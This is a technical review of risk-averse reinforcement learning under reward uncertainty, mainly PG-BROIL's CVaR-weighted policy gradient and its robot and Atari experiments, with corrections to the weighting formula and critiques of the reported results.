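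Javed and colleagues used the plain version of this update for CartPole. For their other tasks they combined it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which takes many gradient steps on each batch. PPO stops rewarding changes in a recorded action's probability beyond a set limit, here 20% of the old probability, which keeps the policy close to the one that produced the data. The PG-BROIL version replaces PPO's usual advantage with w_t. The hypothesis weights stay fixed during the steps on one batch, so the policy may improve under the worst hypothesis until a different one is worst, and the weights won't reflect that change until the next batch.

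### The weights with 20 samples

In the experiments with demonstrations, Javed and colleagues ran the random walk for 20,000 steps, discarded the first 500, and thinned the rest to 20 reward functions. Each has a probability of 0.05. At α = 0.95 the tail is exactly one sample. With λ = 0.8, that sample gets a weight of 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.2/0.05) = 0.24, and each of the others gets 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The table gives the weights for the settings they report for each task:

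| Task | α | λ | Samples in the tail | Weight of each tail sample | Weight of each other sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litter collecting | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Atari Boxing | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2 | 0.365 | 0.015 |
| Arm with an uncertain region | 0.9 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.4325 | 0.0075 |

The weights in each row add up to 1. In the litter task, the 19 samples outside the tail have 76% of the weight, so the blended reward is fairly close to the mean. In Boxing, the two worst samples have 73% of the weight, and for the arm they have 86.5%.

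A tail of one or two samples gives only a rough estimate of the worst 5% or 10% of a posterior. If the samples are independent and the policy is fixed, the worst of 20 returns falls between the 0.3rd and 14th percentiles of the true distribution nine times out of ten. A learner using α = 0.95 may therefore guard against a one-in-300 case in one run and a one-in-seven case in the next. Raising α doesn't help, because for any α of 0.95 or more, the CVaR of 20 equally likely samples is the return under the worst one.

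Increasing the number of independent samples from 20 to 100 reduces the chance of missing a hypothesis with a posterior probability of 5% from 36% to 0.6%. The machine test had 20 samples in the tail at α = 0.99, and getting the same number at α = 0.95 would take 400 samples in total. For linear rewards with two or three features, scoring 400 hypotheses would still take a negligible part of the training time.

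### Where the published weights go wrong

The indicator in the formula for w_t either includes a hypothesis in the tail with its full probability or leaves it out. This is correct for a continuous posterior, where no single hypothesis has any probability. With a finite list of hypotheses, the boundary of the tail can fall partway through a hypothesis's probability, so only part of that probability should count. Javed and colleagues do not discuss this problem. The figures below come from putting their settings into their formula.

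In Pointmass, the value of a gray step is −500 with probability 0.05, and α is 0.96, so the tail is 4% of the distribution. For any policy that enters the gray region, the −500 hypothesis fills the whole tail. The CVaR is then the return under that hypothesis, and its gradient should have a weight of 1, but the formula gives it a weight of 0.05/0.04 = 1.25.

| Situation | Probability at or below σ\* | Tail share, 1 − α | Tail weight in the formula | Exact weight |
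|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass, policy enters the gray region | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.25 | 1 |
| CartPole, cart left of the centre | 0.143 | 0.05 | 2.86 | 1 |
| 20 samples at α = 0.95, σ\* set to the second-worst return | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2 | 1 |
| Pointmass, no rollout enters the gray region | 1 | 0.04 | 25 | 1 |

The first error is small. At λ = 0.45, the update points in the direction that would be right for λ = 0.40. The error matters more in CartPole, where each of the seven hypotheses has a probability of one in seven, nearly three times the tail share. The exact objective favours the centre of the track only when λ is below one third, but the inflated weight would make the update push the cart towards the centre at any λ below about 0.59.

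The third row of the table results from a tie. With 20 equally likely samples and α = 0.95, every σ between the worst return and the second-worst gives the same value in step 3. If the search picks the second-worst, the indicator includes two samples in a tail that should contain one. At α = 0.9, it can similarly include three samples instead of two. Always choosing the lowest tied σ avoids this.

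In the last row, the policy has stayed out of the gray region for a whole batch, so its return is the same under all five hypotheses. All five returns then equal the threshold, so the indicator includes every hypothesis. The tail term is 25 times too large, and it drops back to 1.25 as soon as one rollout touches the gray region.

*Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (2015) contains what is needed for a correction. It treats CVaR as the result of an opponent's reweighting, with 1/(1 − α) as the largest permitted factor and adjusted probabilities that must add up to 1. Outcomes strictly worse than the threshold get the full factor, and outcomes strictly better get nothing. Applied to reward hypotheses, the tail share c_i should therefore be:

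- p_i / (1 − α) if v_i < σ\*;
- a portion of whatever is still missing from a total of 1 if v_i = σ\*, for example in proportion to p_i;
- 0 if v_i > σ\*.

The weight of hypothesis i is then λp_i + (1 − λ)c_i. This formula gives the exact weight in every row of the table, and with 20 samples it gives 0.24 and 0.04 whichever of the tied thresholds the search picks. The correction takes a few lines of code. The finding that lowering λ makes the policies more cautious still holds, but a nominal λ in these tasks can correspond to a lower λ in the objective as written.

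### Instability near λ = 0

A policy trained at λ = 0 maximises only CVaR, so no other setting should reach a higher CVaR. In Pointmass, however, the policy that Javed and colleagues trained at λ = 0 had both a lower CVaR and a lower average return than the one they trained at λ = 0.2, so the optimisation must have failed. They say training is unstable when λ is close to zero and think the indicator function is the likely cause.

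CartPole, where the reward is b times the cart's position, is a simple example of how an indicator can do this. When the cart is slightly left of the centre, the worst hypothesis is b = 0.2 and the exact gradient pushes the cart right with strength 0.2, but when it is slightly right of the centre, the worst hypothesis is b = −1 and the gradient pushes it left with strength 1. The push does not fade as the cart nears the centre, so a learner with a fixed step size keeps overshooting. The two gradients differ by 1.2 × (1 − λ), which is largest at λ = 0.

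Noise in the rollouts adds to the problem. In a batch of 40 rollouts, a single gray step lowers the estimated return under Pointmass's −500 hypothesis by 12.5. At λ = 0, the update has no average-return term to steady it, and the learner relies entirely on a few rare events. The estimated CVaR is also too low on average, because the learner selects the worst hypotheses using the same noisy scores that it then averages. The sudden changes in the size of the tail term, from 25 to 1.25, could be another cause if the implementation doesn't rescale its weights in each batch. Nobody has reported a test that separates these explanations.

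The obvious remedy for a sharp threshold is a smooth risk measure, and Javed and colleagues also derived the update for entropic risk. It keeps the same loop but skips the search for σ\*. The weight of hypothesis i becomes

p_i · (λ + (1 − λ) · exp(−ηv_i) / Σ_j p_j exp(−ηv_j)).

Hypotheses with lower returns get more weight, but the weight changes gradually, and the total is always 1.

Suppose η = 0.001, the value they used in CartPole, and λ = 0. The −500 hypothesis, which has a probability of 0.05, then gets a weight of 0.08 for a Pointmass policy with one gray step and 0.91 for a policy with ten. CVaR at α = 0.96 would give it a weight of 1 in both cases. The entropic version is therefore nearly risk-neutral about a brief excursion into the gray region and becomes cautious only when the possible loss is large. If η was similarly small in their Pointmass test, this would explain why the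 robot still clipped the edge of the gray region at λ = 0 and 0.2.

Results were otherwise similar to those with CVaR, including the stability of training in CartPole. In the litter task the best λ was 0.7, compared with 0.8 for CVaR. Javed and colleagues used η = 1 there, which gives a hypothesis whose return is 5 points lower 148 times as much weight relative to its probability. That is close to putting all the tail weight on the worst of 20 samples, as CVaR does at α = 0.95, so the agreement between the two measures is not surprising. The similar stability in CartPole is some evidence that the indicator is not the only cause of unstable training, though η can also be large enough to make the smooth weights change nearly as abruptly as it does.

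### What convergence proofs cover

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL but did not prove that it converges. The closest general result comes from Wang, Lin and Zhou (2025), in *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions*. Their algorithm also follows the gradient of a risk measure over a posterior, and CVaR is one of the measures it allows. The uncertainty is about the transition probabilities, however, while the loss function is given. After T updates, each using r samples from the posterior, they bound the expected size of the remaining gradient by a constant times

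1/√T + 1/√r.

Halving the bound therefore takes four times as many updates and four times as many samples per update, or sixteen times as many samples in total. The bound applies to a policy picked at random from the whole training run, not to the final policy.

A small gradient means the policy is near a stationary point, which may not be the best policy. The proof also assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with the policy's parameters, and CVaR over a short list of hypotheses breaks this assumption wherever the worst hypothesis changes, as at the centre of the CartPole track. Wang and colleagues draw new posterior samples for every update, while PG-BROIL takes its samples as an input and keeps them throughout training. With a fixed set of 20, more updates can bring the policy closer to the optimum for those 20 reward functions but can't correct for the parts of the posterior they miss.

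Wang and colleagues prove convergence to the globally best policy in a version that keeps collecting data, but only as the amount of data grows without limit and the posterior settles on the true environment. They explain that with a fixed posterior, their problem can have local optima that are not global. The same policy produces different visit frequencies in different environments, and the planner must choose a set of frequencies, one for each environment, that a single policy can produce. Averaging two such sets generally gives frequencies that would require a different policy in each environment, so the set of permitted choices is not convex.

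Reward uncertainty doesn't cause this difficulty, because each policy has a single set of visit frequencies whatever the reward. The linear program works for the same reason. The soft-robust objective is then an example of what Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, call a hidden convex problem. It looks difficult in the policy's parameters but becomes convex after an invertible change of variables. They prove that basic stochastic gradient methods reach the global optimum of such problems without computing the change of variables, even when the objective is non-smooth. This suggests that a learner hedging against an unknown reward could find the best policy by gradient steps alone, at least with a finite set of states and a separate parameter for each action probability.

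This result doesn't cover neural network policies, because many parameter settings produce the same policy, so the change of variables is no longer invertible. A neural network may also be unable to represent the best hedge. Continuous-control policies usually draw each action from a single bell curve around the network's output, so they can't randomize between going left and right around an obstacle without sometimes driving into it.

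*Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) gives a policy-gradient method with convergence guarantees for pure worst-case planning. It allows the uncertain rewards in different states to be linked, as they are when a single weight applies to every puddle. Step-by-step planning can miss the best policy when rewards are linked. The method uses the ordinary policy gradient, calculated under whichever reward is currently worst for the policy. PG-BROIL does the same when λ = 0 and the tail contains one sample.

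Wang and colleagues also tested their algorithm on Frozen Lake, a small grid task, with 50 independent datasets of each size. The table gives the average loss under the true dynamics, where the best possible value is 32.50:

| Method | 5 data points | 50 data points |
|---|---|---|
| Single best estimate of the dynamics | 37.06 | 33.34 |
| Posterior mean | 33.89 | 32.78 |
| CVaR at level 0.5 | 33.10 | 32.76 |
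| CVaR at level 0.9 | 32.85 | 32.74 |

With five data points, most of the improvement came from using a posterior instead of a single estimate, and caution added a further gain about a third as large. Caution lowered both the average loss and its variability, even though the posterior-mean policy is designed to do best on average. With 50 data points, the posterior mean and the two CVaR settings were within 0.05 of one another.

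## Robot and game experiments with three to five preferences

The tests with a known distribution over rewards did not show whether hedging helps when the learner has to infer that distribution from a few preferences. Javed and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks in a paper presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2021. They attribute PG-BROIL's better performance to hedging. That explanation fits the task in which a robot arm reached past an unfamiliar region much better than it fits the litter-collecting task, where the learner that ignored risk seems to have failed at its own objective.

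### Three tasks and five baselines

| | TrashBot | Reacher | Atari Boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Demonstrations | One of the researchers steered the robot | An agent at different stages of training | Four episodes by one barely trained agent |
| Basis of the labels | Human judgement | True reward | Game score |
| Reward features | In the gray region, in the white region, picked up trash | At the target, in the uncertain region | Hit the opponent, got hit, stayed away from the opponent |
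| α | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| λ | 0.8, the best tried | 0.15 | 0.3, the best tried |
| Seeds | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Training steps | 200,000 | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

A seed is one complete training run with its own random numbers. Each trained policy played 100 test episodes. The researchers hand-coded all the features as yes-or-no signals, so none of the learners had to discover candidate features.

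Five other algorithms served as baselines. Two of them learn a reward from the same preferences and features as PG-BROIL, and comparisons with these two are the most relevant to hedging. Preference-based reinforcement learning (PBRL) optimises the MLE reward, and Bayesian REX optimises the mean reward, which is also PG-BROIL's objective at λ = 1.

Behavioural cloning, GAIL and RAIL cannot use a ranking, so in TrashBot Javed and colleagues gave them only the better demonstration from each pair. This keeps the methods from copying the worse runs, but the better run of a pair may still be poor. In one of the demonstrations the robot circles a piece of trash without picking it up, and the policy learned by behavioural cloning did the same in its failed episodes. Outperforming these three methods is therefore evidence that the ranking and the features are useful, but not much evidence about the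 effect of caution.

### Collecting litter after three preferences

TrashBot has the same controls and momentum as the Pointmass robot, but it moves without random noise. Trash lies in the central part of a white region surrounded by gray boundary regions. Whenever the robot picks up a piece, a new one appears at a random place in the white region. Of the three preferences, one favours a run that collects trash, another favours a run that stays out of the gray region, and the third favours a run that does better at both.

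The table gives averages per 100-step episode, with one standard deviation:

| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the gray region |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| PBRL (MLE reward) | 2.6 ± 1.5 | 1.2 ± 2.7 |
| Bayesian REX (mean reward) | 1.6 ± 1.3 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.8 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

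PG-BROIL collected more than five times as much trash as the mean-reward learner and more than three times as much as the MLE learner. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large across ten seeds.

Javed and colleagues attribute the gaps to the learned weights. The MLE reward put most of its weight on TRASH and a small positive weight on WHITE. They suspect that training got stuck at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, where the robot got most of its reward by staying on white. The mean reward penalised GRAY and gave WHITE and TRASH roughly equal weights, which they think left little incentive to collect trash. The robot wandered over the whole white region and sometimes built up too much speed and slid into the gray. PG-BROIL's hypotheses included some with a negative WHITE weight, which penalised idling.

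### A robot that fell short of its own objective

The best policy at λ = 0.8 normally gives up some average return to do better in the bad cases, so it can't have a higher return under the mean reward than the best policy at λ = 1. The TrashBot results appear to contradict this.

The published averages are enough for a check if we assume some weights. The weights below are illustrative, chosen to match the descriptions of the two learned rewards. The returns assume that each of the 100 steps is either gray or white.

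| Reward | GRAY | WHITE | TRASH | Return of the baseline trained on it | Return of PG-BROIL's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the MLE reward | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Like the mean reward | −0.3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 34.8 | 37.9 |

PG-BROIL's policy has the higher return in both rows, and the exact weights hardly matter. It collected more trash and spent fewer steps on gray, so it does better under any reward that values trash and prefers white to gray. The mean-reward learner therefore missed a policy with a higher return under its own reward. That reward made collecting trash worthwhile, but training failed to exploit it.

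One possible cause is the large, nearly constant reward for being on white. Under the illustrative mean reward, an idle robot earns 35 per episode, and each piece of trash adds 0.35, or one percent of that. Early in training, when a robot finds trash only by accident, such a small signal is hard to distinguish from noise.

Hedging would reduce the reward for idling. At λ = 0.8, the blended reward is 80% the mean reward and 20% the worst hypothesis for the current policy. For an idle robot, the worst hypothesis is one that penalises white, say (−0.5, −0.2, 0.3), which makes the blend (−0.34, 0.24, 0.34). Idling then earns 24 instead of 35, while a piece of trash is worth almost as much as before. The trade-off between trash and gray steps also barely changes, with a piece of trash worth 0.54 gray steps under the mean reward and 0.59 under the blend. The problem would be almost the same for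 an exact planner, but it might be easier for a gradient learner.

Cutting the background by one third seems too small a change to explain a fivefold difference on its own. The worst hypothesis also changes as the policy changes, which may have moved the robot away from poor behavior that a fixed reward would not have corrected. Alternatively, the baselines may have needed more training, since 200,000 steps is only 2,000 episodes. Javed and colleagues report longer training for GAIL but not for the two reward-learning baselines.

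A user with this robot and this training algorithm would still have been better off with PG-BROIL. But the benefit differs from protection against a wrong reward function, and a simpler change might provide it. In episodes of fixed length, subtracting the WHITE weight from both the WHITE and GRAY weights removes the background without changing which policy is best.

The robot's movements had no noise, which also weakens the comparison with RAIL, a method that guards against unlucky runs. The only randomness came from where new trash appeared and from the policy's own choices, so RAIL had little to protect against.

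### Two sets of numbers for the same task

The appendix contains another TrashBot comparison, intended to find out whether more training would help GAIL. It includes a new result for PG-BROIL:

| Method | Where reported | Training steps | Trash collected | Steps in the gray region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | Main text | 200,000 | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| GAIL | Appendix | 200,000 | 2.27 ± 1.66 | 5.08 ± 13.01 |
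| GAIL | Appendix | 4.1 million | 2.88 ± 1.66 | 3.73 ± 7.98 |
| GAIL | Appendix | 16.4 million | 3.32 ± 1.66 | 0.35 ± 1.79 |
| PG-BROIL | Main text | 200,000 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |
| PG-BROIL | Appendix | 200,000 | 9.20 ± 2.19 | 2.04 ± 5.94 |

The two PG-BROIL results agree about trash but differ by a factor of twenty on steps in the gray region. The appendix averages over 100 test episodes and doesn't give the number of seeds, so its figures may come from a single training run. The ten seeds in the main text average 0.1 gray steps, so their averages add up to at most 1.5, allowing for rounding, and none of them can be the appendix's 2.04. The appendix must therefore describe a separate run or different settings.

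The spreads don't match either. An episode contains a whole number of gray steps, and whole numbers that average 0.1 have a standard deviation of about 0.3 or more, so the reported 0.1 can't be the variation between episodes. It may be the variation between the averages of the ten seeds. For trash, a spread of 0.5 between episodes would mean that nearly every episode ended with exactly eight or nine pieces, which is hard to believe when new trash appears at random places. GAIL's 1.5 is close to the 1.66 that the appendix gives for 100 episodes. The main table therefore seems to mix two kinds of spread, and PG-BROIL's small one doesn't show that it is unusually consistent. In the appendix, its trash counts vary more than GAIL's.

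The claim that PG-BROIL collects far more trash still holds, but the claim that it also keeps out of the gray region is less well supported. It spent 2.04 steps there, compared with 1.2 for both reward-learning baselines in the main table and 0.35 for the longest-trained GAIL policy. Javed and colleagues write that longer training did not make GAIL consistently better on both measures, although in the appendix figures both improve with each increase in training. Even so, GAIL's best trash count is well under half of PG-BROIL's.

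The choice of λ is a smaller reason for doubt. The main table reports results for the λ that did best on trash collected and gray steps, which the learner is not supposed to know. Mean-reward training is one of PG-BROIL's possible settings, so picking the best of several settings can only make PG-BROIL look as good as mean-reward training or better. Performance also varied between neighbouring settings, and the researchers illustrate PG-BROIL's failures with a run at λ = 0.7.

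### Reaching past an unknown region

Reacher separates hedging from ease of training more clearly, because the preferences contain no information about one of its features. It uses the same arm, target and uncertain region as the earlier test with a known distribution. The region could contain something fragile.

To get demonstrations, Javed and colleagues trained an agent for 100 episodes and saved its policy at every episode. They chose six of the resulting 100 demonstrations, all with clearly different rewards, ranked them by the true reward, and compared each with the next, which gave five error-free preferences. The uncertain region was far from the target in every demonstration, and the arm never entered it. The researchers then moved the target to random positions for both training and testing, so that the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target.

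| Method | Steps in the uncertain region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11.3 ± 27.4 | 39.9 ± 62.3 |
| GAIL | 2.3 ± 1.7 | 5.1 ± 13.0 |
| RAIL | 2.1 ± 1.2 | 4.6 ± 27.0 |
| PBRL (MLE reward) | 28.4 ± 37.7 | 16.8 ± 30.4 |
| Bayesian REX (mean reward) | 13.5 ± 35.0 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |
| PG-BROIL, λ = 0.15 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 102.0 ± 60.5 |

Episodes lasted 200 steps. Only PG-BROIL both avoided the region and spent much of the episode at the target. GAIL and RAIL avoided the region almost as well but hardly ever reached the target, so a low count in the first column doesn't by itself indicate caution.

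The region's weight ranged from −1 to +1 across the reward hypotheses. It happened to be positive in both the mean reward and the MLE reward, and the arms trained on those rewards often entered the region.

That positive sign carries almost no information. As with the courtyard's puddle, the preferences fit either sign equally well, so if the prior is symmetric around zero, the exact posterior mean of the weight is zero. If the samples are spread evenly between −1 and +1, an average over 20 of them typically lands about 0.13 above or below zero by chance. With different samples, the mean reward might have included a small penalty for the region, which would have given the Bayesian REX arm a reason to avoid it. If all three seeds shared one posterior, the same chance error affected all of them.

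The sign of the MLE weight on the region is just as arbitrary. Suppose the better demonstration always spent longer at the target. With the overall size of the weights fixed, the likelihood is highest when the target has all the weight and the region has none. But the software searched for the best reward with a random walk, which stops near the maximum, not exactly at it. If the squared weights must add up to 1, a target weight of 0.99 still allows a region weight of 0.14 or −0.14.

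PBRL's results also suggest that its arm, like the mean-reward robot in TrashBot, did badly at its own objective, which was to maximize return under the MLE reward. The arm spent 28.4 steps in the region and only 16.8 at the target. PG-BROIL's policy would have a higher return than PBRL's under that reward unless the region's weight was more than three times the target's. The arm may have entered a region with a small positive reward and stayed because leaving meant losing that reward for a while.

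The useful comparison is therefore with Bayesian REX. PG-BROIL and Bayesian REX spent similar amounts of time at the target, since the difference of 7.5 steps is small next to spreads of 60 and 70, but PG-BROIL spent far less time in the region. Under the mean reward, its policy would give up nothing as long as the region's weight was less than about 64% of the target's, which is very likely for a weight that should average zero. Avoiding the region removed a possible loss while giving up almost no expected return. The soft-robust objective should produce this behaviour when two routes are nearly tied on average and only one is risky, and there is no sign in the task that an easier optimisation problem explains the result.

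It is unclear whether the arm was right to avoid the region, because the results table gives step counts and not returns under the true reward. In the version of the task with a known prior, the region was more likely to hold a bonus than a penalty. If it held a bonus here too, the Bayesian REX arm would have gained from its visits. The experiment is good evidence that PG-BROIL avoids features whose reward is uncertain, which is useful when an unknown object on the table might break.

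Three seeds are also very few. Episodes from the same seed share a policy, so 300 test episodes are not 300 independent trials. If PG-BROIL and a baseline were equally good, there would still be a one-in-twenty chance that all three PG-BROIL runs beat all three baseline runs.

### Boxing

In Atari Boxing, two fighters seen from above try to punch each other. The game score is the number of hits the agent lands minus the number it takes. Javed and colleagues trained an agent for five epochs, or about 20,000 steps, and recorded four episodes of its play. They ranked the episodes by score and compared each with the next, which gave three preferences.

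PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 with λ = 0.3, its best setting. The five baselines scored between −15.0 ± 8.2 and 1.7 ± 5.3, and four of them were within two points of zero. Of the three tests, only this one measures performance with the true reward, so the gain is easier to interpret than a count of steps in an unfamiliar region.

The weights again suggest a reason, since the mean and MLE rewards both put a high weight on landing hits and neglected the risk of being hit. An agent that maximises such a reward stays close to its opponent and gets hit in return. To see how hedging could help, suppose the posterior gives 60% to a reward that counts only hits landed, and 40% to one that gives 0.5 for each hit landed and −0.5 for each hit taken.

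| Style | Hits landed | Hits taken | Return if only landing counts | Return if both count | Mean | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brawler | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Careful boxer | 30 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 22.8 | 24 |

A learner that maximises the mean chooses to brawl. At α = 0.9, the second reward makes up the whole tail for both styles, so CVaR is 0 for the brawler and 12 for the careful boxer. With λ = 0.3, the soft-robust values are 7.2 and 15.2 respectively. The cautious learner boxes carefully and wins by a wide margin because the hypothesis it guarded against was closest to the truth.

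The published scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it, because a score near zero can mean that both fighters land many punches or that neither lands any. Separate counts of hits landed and hits taken would show whether the mean-reward agent traded many punches or failed to learn, as probably happened in TrashBot. Readers would also need those counts to calculate how PG-BROIL's policy would score under the mean reward.

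All four demonstrations also came from one weak agent. Their scores differ largely by chance, so they cover a narrow range of boxing styles. This makes the preferences ambiguous in the way the method is designed for, but a different four episodes could easily have produced a different posterior. The size of the advantage in a repetition is even less certain because the experiment used three seeds, the spread was more than half the average, and λ was chosen for its score.

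### Controls that would isolate hedging

The easiest check, which needs no new training, is to multiply each finished policy's average feature counts by the weights of all 20 hypotheses to get its mean return and CVaR. If a policy trained at a lower λ has a better CVaR and a slightly worse mean, hedging worked as intended. If it has a better CVaR and a clearly better mean, something went wrong in training the policy with the higher λ.

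Several controls would require new runs:

- Train the two reward-learning baselines for longer, and without the constant reward for being on white. If the mean-reward robot then collects eight pieces of trash, its earlier failure had nothing to do with risk.
- Give the extra weight to a randomly chosen hypothesis at each update instead of the worst one. This keeps the changing reward and removes the caution, so it would show whether looking at the bad cases matters.
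- Train an agent on the true reward. Without knowing how well such an agent does, it is hard to say whether 8.4 pieces of trash or a boxing score of 23.9 is close to the limit.
- In Reacher, draw a fresh posterior for every seed, and score the policies with the region harmful, harmless and beneficial in turn.
- Add a fixed penalty to the mean reward for any feature that none of the demonstrations contain. This rule needs no posterior and no CVaR, and it would probably avoid the region in Reacher just as well. It would do nothing in TrashBot, where the demonstrations contain all three features and the doubt is about how to divide the credit.

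The experiments also need repeating with different preferences. All ten TrashBot seeds used the same three pairs of demonstrations, which one of the researchers had recorded with a particular lesson in mind for each pair. The results therefore varied across seeds only because of random numbers in inference and training. With so few labels, the choice of preferences may be a larger source of variation. Another user's three preferences might repeat the same lesson or contain a mistake. The Reacher and Boxing labels could not contain mistakes, because the true reward generated them.

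Experimenters should fix the settings before the test. The three experiments used λ values of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.3, with no obvious rule for choosing them. A user who could tune λ by measuring performance under the true reward would have little need to infer a reward.

### Later tests

A limited search of preprints up to October 2026 found no independent replication of these three experiments, no test of PG-BROIL on a physical robot, and no later comparison of hedged and mean-reward policies learned from three to five preferences. A fuller search of citations and theses might find such work.

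The closest recent comparison uses expert demonstrations instead of preferences. In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues inferred reward posteriors on 100 random 8-by-8 grids and derived two policies from each posterior, one to maximize mean return and one to maximize CVaR over the worst 10%. For every inference method they tried, the CVaR policy did better in the worst cases but had a lower mean return. The theory predicts this trade-off, but it did not appear in the TrashBot results. Planning on a small grid is easy, so a policy optimized for mean return is unlikely to fall short of the best possible mean there.

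Their evaluation also avoids the weakness of testing a cautious policy against the distribution it trained on, because it scores the policies from all the methods under one reference posterior, from a method called ValueWalk. Their own method came close to the reference on mean return but lagged further behind on CVaR. They take this as a sign that it captured the tail of the posterior less well than the mean. Hedging depends on that tail, so a learner that hedges, such as PG-BROIL with its 20 posterior samples, needs a more accurate posterior than one that only averages.

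The policy that is optimal under the true reward did poorly when evaluated under the posterior, especially on CVaR. It was optimized for a known reward, so it was not designed to avoid states whose reward the learner is unsure about. A cautious learner would therefore reject it as too risky. CVaR under the posterior measures how well a policy suits what the learner knows, which can differ greatly from how well the policy performs under the true reward.

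The closest work on physical hardware is by Merker and colleagues, who ran trajectories on a Franka arm in 2026 after ten preference queries. The arm carried a knife through a kitchen that contained a cat and a stove, and the initial demonstrations gave too little information about one feature of the task. They did all the learning offline with a bank of trajectories from a simulated kitchen and ran only the top-ranked ones on the real arm. A baseline called Random moved the knife closer to the cat or the stove when the demonstrations gave too little information about that hazard. The experiment compared priors and ways of choosing queries, and none of the methods hedged against the remaining uncertainty.

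It did expose a problem that hand-made features can hide in a simulation. The stove feature measures the distance to the stove's centre, so the arm can pass close to the stove's edge while the measured distance still seems safe. Every reward hypothesis built on that feature has the same flaw, so a learner that hedges between them would have it too.

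## Where hedging fails and what another preference adds

Hedging can help the learner avoid a bad policy only if some of the reward hypotheses give that policy a low reward. If they all give it a high reward, hedging makes no difference, and if some wrongly give a good policy a low reward, hedging does harm. The Atari tests that Brown and colleagues published in 2020, which used the Bayesian REX posterior to judge finished policies with known true scores, include an example of each case.

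### A lower bound on a policy's return

They judged each policy by running it 100 times, averaging its feature counts and multiplying the averages by the weights of every reward hypothesis. They then took the 5th percentile of the resulting returns, which is VaR at level 0.95 and roughly the 488th-lowest of about 9,750 samples. If the posterior is correct, the policy's true expected return is at least this high with 95% probability.

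In the shooting game Beam Rider, they took four snapshots, A to D, of an agent that trained on the true score, and added a policy that does nothing:

| Policy | Mean return | 5th percentile | True score | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 480.6 | 1,373 |
| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703.4 | 1,413 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,828.5 | 2,390 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,586.7 | 2,965 |
| Do nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0.0 | 99,994 |

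A learner that maximized only the mean return would do nothing. Idling earns a mean reward of about 0.001 per step, compared with 0.019 for D, but the idle ship survives until the emulator times out, so its total is higher. However, the hypotheses assign different rewards to idling, and the differences add up over nearly 100,000 steps. At the 5th percentile, idling earns about −0.016 per step, or −1,557.1 in total. If the 5th percentile is used in place of CVaR, D scores higher than idling on the soft-robust objective at any λ below about 0.97.

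The bound reflects more than episode length. One of the researchers recorded four ways of playing Beam Rider, each for 1,000 steps. In one recording, the researcher only pretended to play, moving and shooting but avoiding hits. That recording had a lower mean and 5th percentile than one of a clumsy but sincere attempt. The true scores were in the same order.

### A strong policy that looked dangerous

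Hedging backfires in Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to break rows of bricks. In the table below, the strong policy was trained on the MAP reward, and the do-nothing policy never releases the ball. The last two columns show results for the same policies after Brown and colleagues added two more ranked rollouts.

| Policy | True score | Mean, before | 5th percentile, before | Mean, after | 5th percentile, after |
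|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Strong policy | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Do nothing | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

At first the strong policy has the best mean and by far the worst 5th percentile. Brown and colleagues think this is because the best demonstration scored only 32, so no demonstration hit the top rows. The rankings could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower bricks.

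The published figures allow a further calculation, which Brown and colleagues did not make. With the 5th percentile in place of CVaR, the soft-robust value is 6.2 + 7.7λ for D, 1.0 + 40.2λ for doing nothing, and −370.2 + 468.4λ for the strong policy. The learner's choice is then:

| λ | Policy chosen | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.16 | D | 41.2 |
| 0.16 to about 0.87 | Do nothing | 0.0 |
| Above about 0.87 | Strong policy | 401.0 |

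For most values of λ, hedging selects the worst policy on the list. The thresholds are approximate because CVaR can't be higher than the 5th percentile and is probably lower for all three policies.

Brown and colleagues corrected the posterior by adding two rollouts to the ranking, one from the strong policy above the 12 original demonstrations and one from the idle policy below them, and sampling again. The strong policy then scored best on both measures, so the learner would choose it at any λ. The two additions provide up to 25 new pairwise preferences, 12 between each rollout and the demonstrations and one between the two rollouts.

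This repair got an easy test because it was checked on the same two policies that had just been ranked. Nobody trained a new agent on the repaired posterior to see whether it would find another flaw. The negative returns for doing nothing suggest that the prior's rule against a negative return for the lowest-ranked demonstration did not apply to the new idle rollout. Applying the rule there would have weakened the correction.

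### Errors that every hypothesis shares

In Seaquest, a submarine game, the idle policy again scored zero. It had a mean of 2,471.6 and a 5th percentile of 842.5, compared with 55.8 and 25.3 for snapshot D, which scored 887.6. Because the idle policy was higher on both measures, no λ would have helped. Brown and colleagues note that most rewards learned for Atari games encourage long play. After they added one ranked 3,000-step segment of idling, the idle policy's mean fell to −321.7 and its 5th percentile to −578.2.

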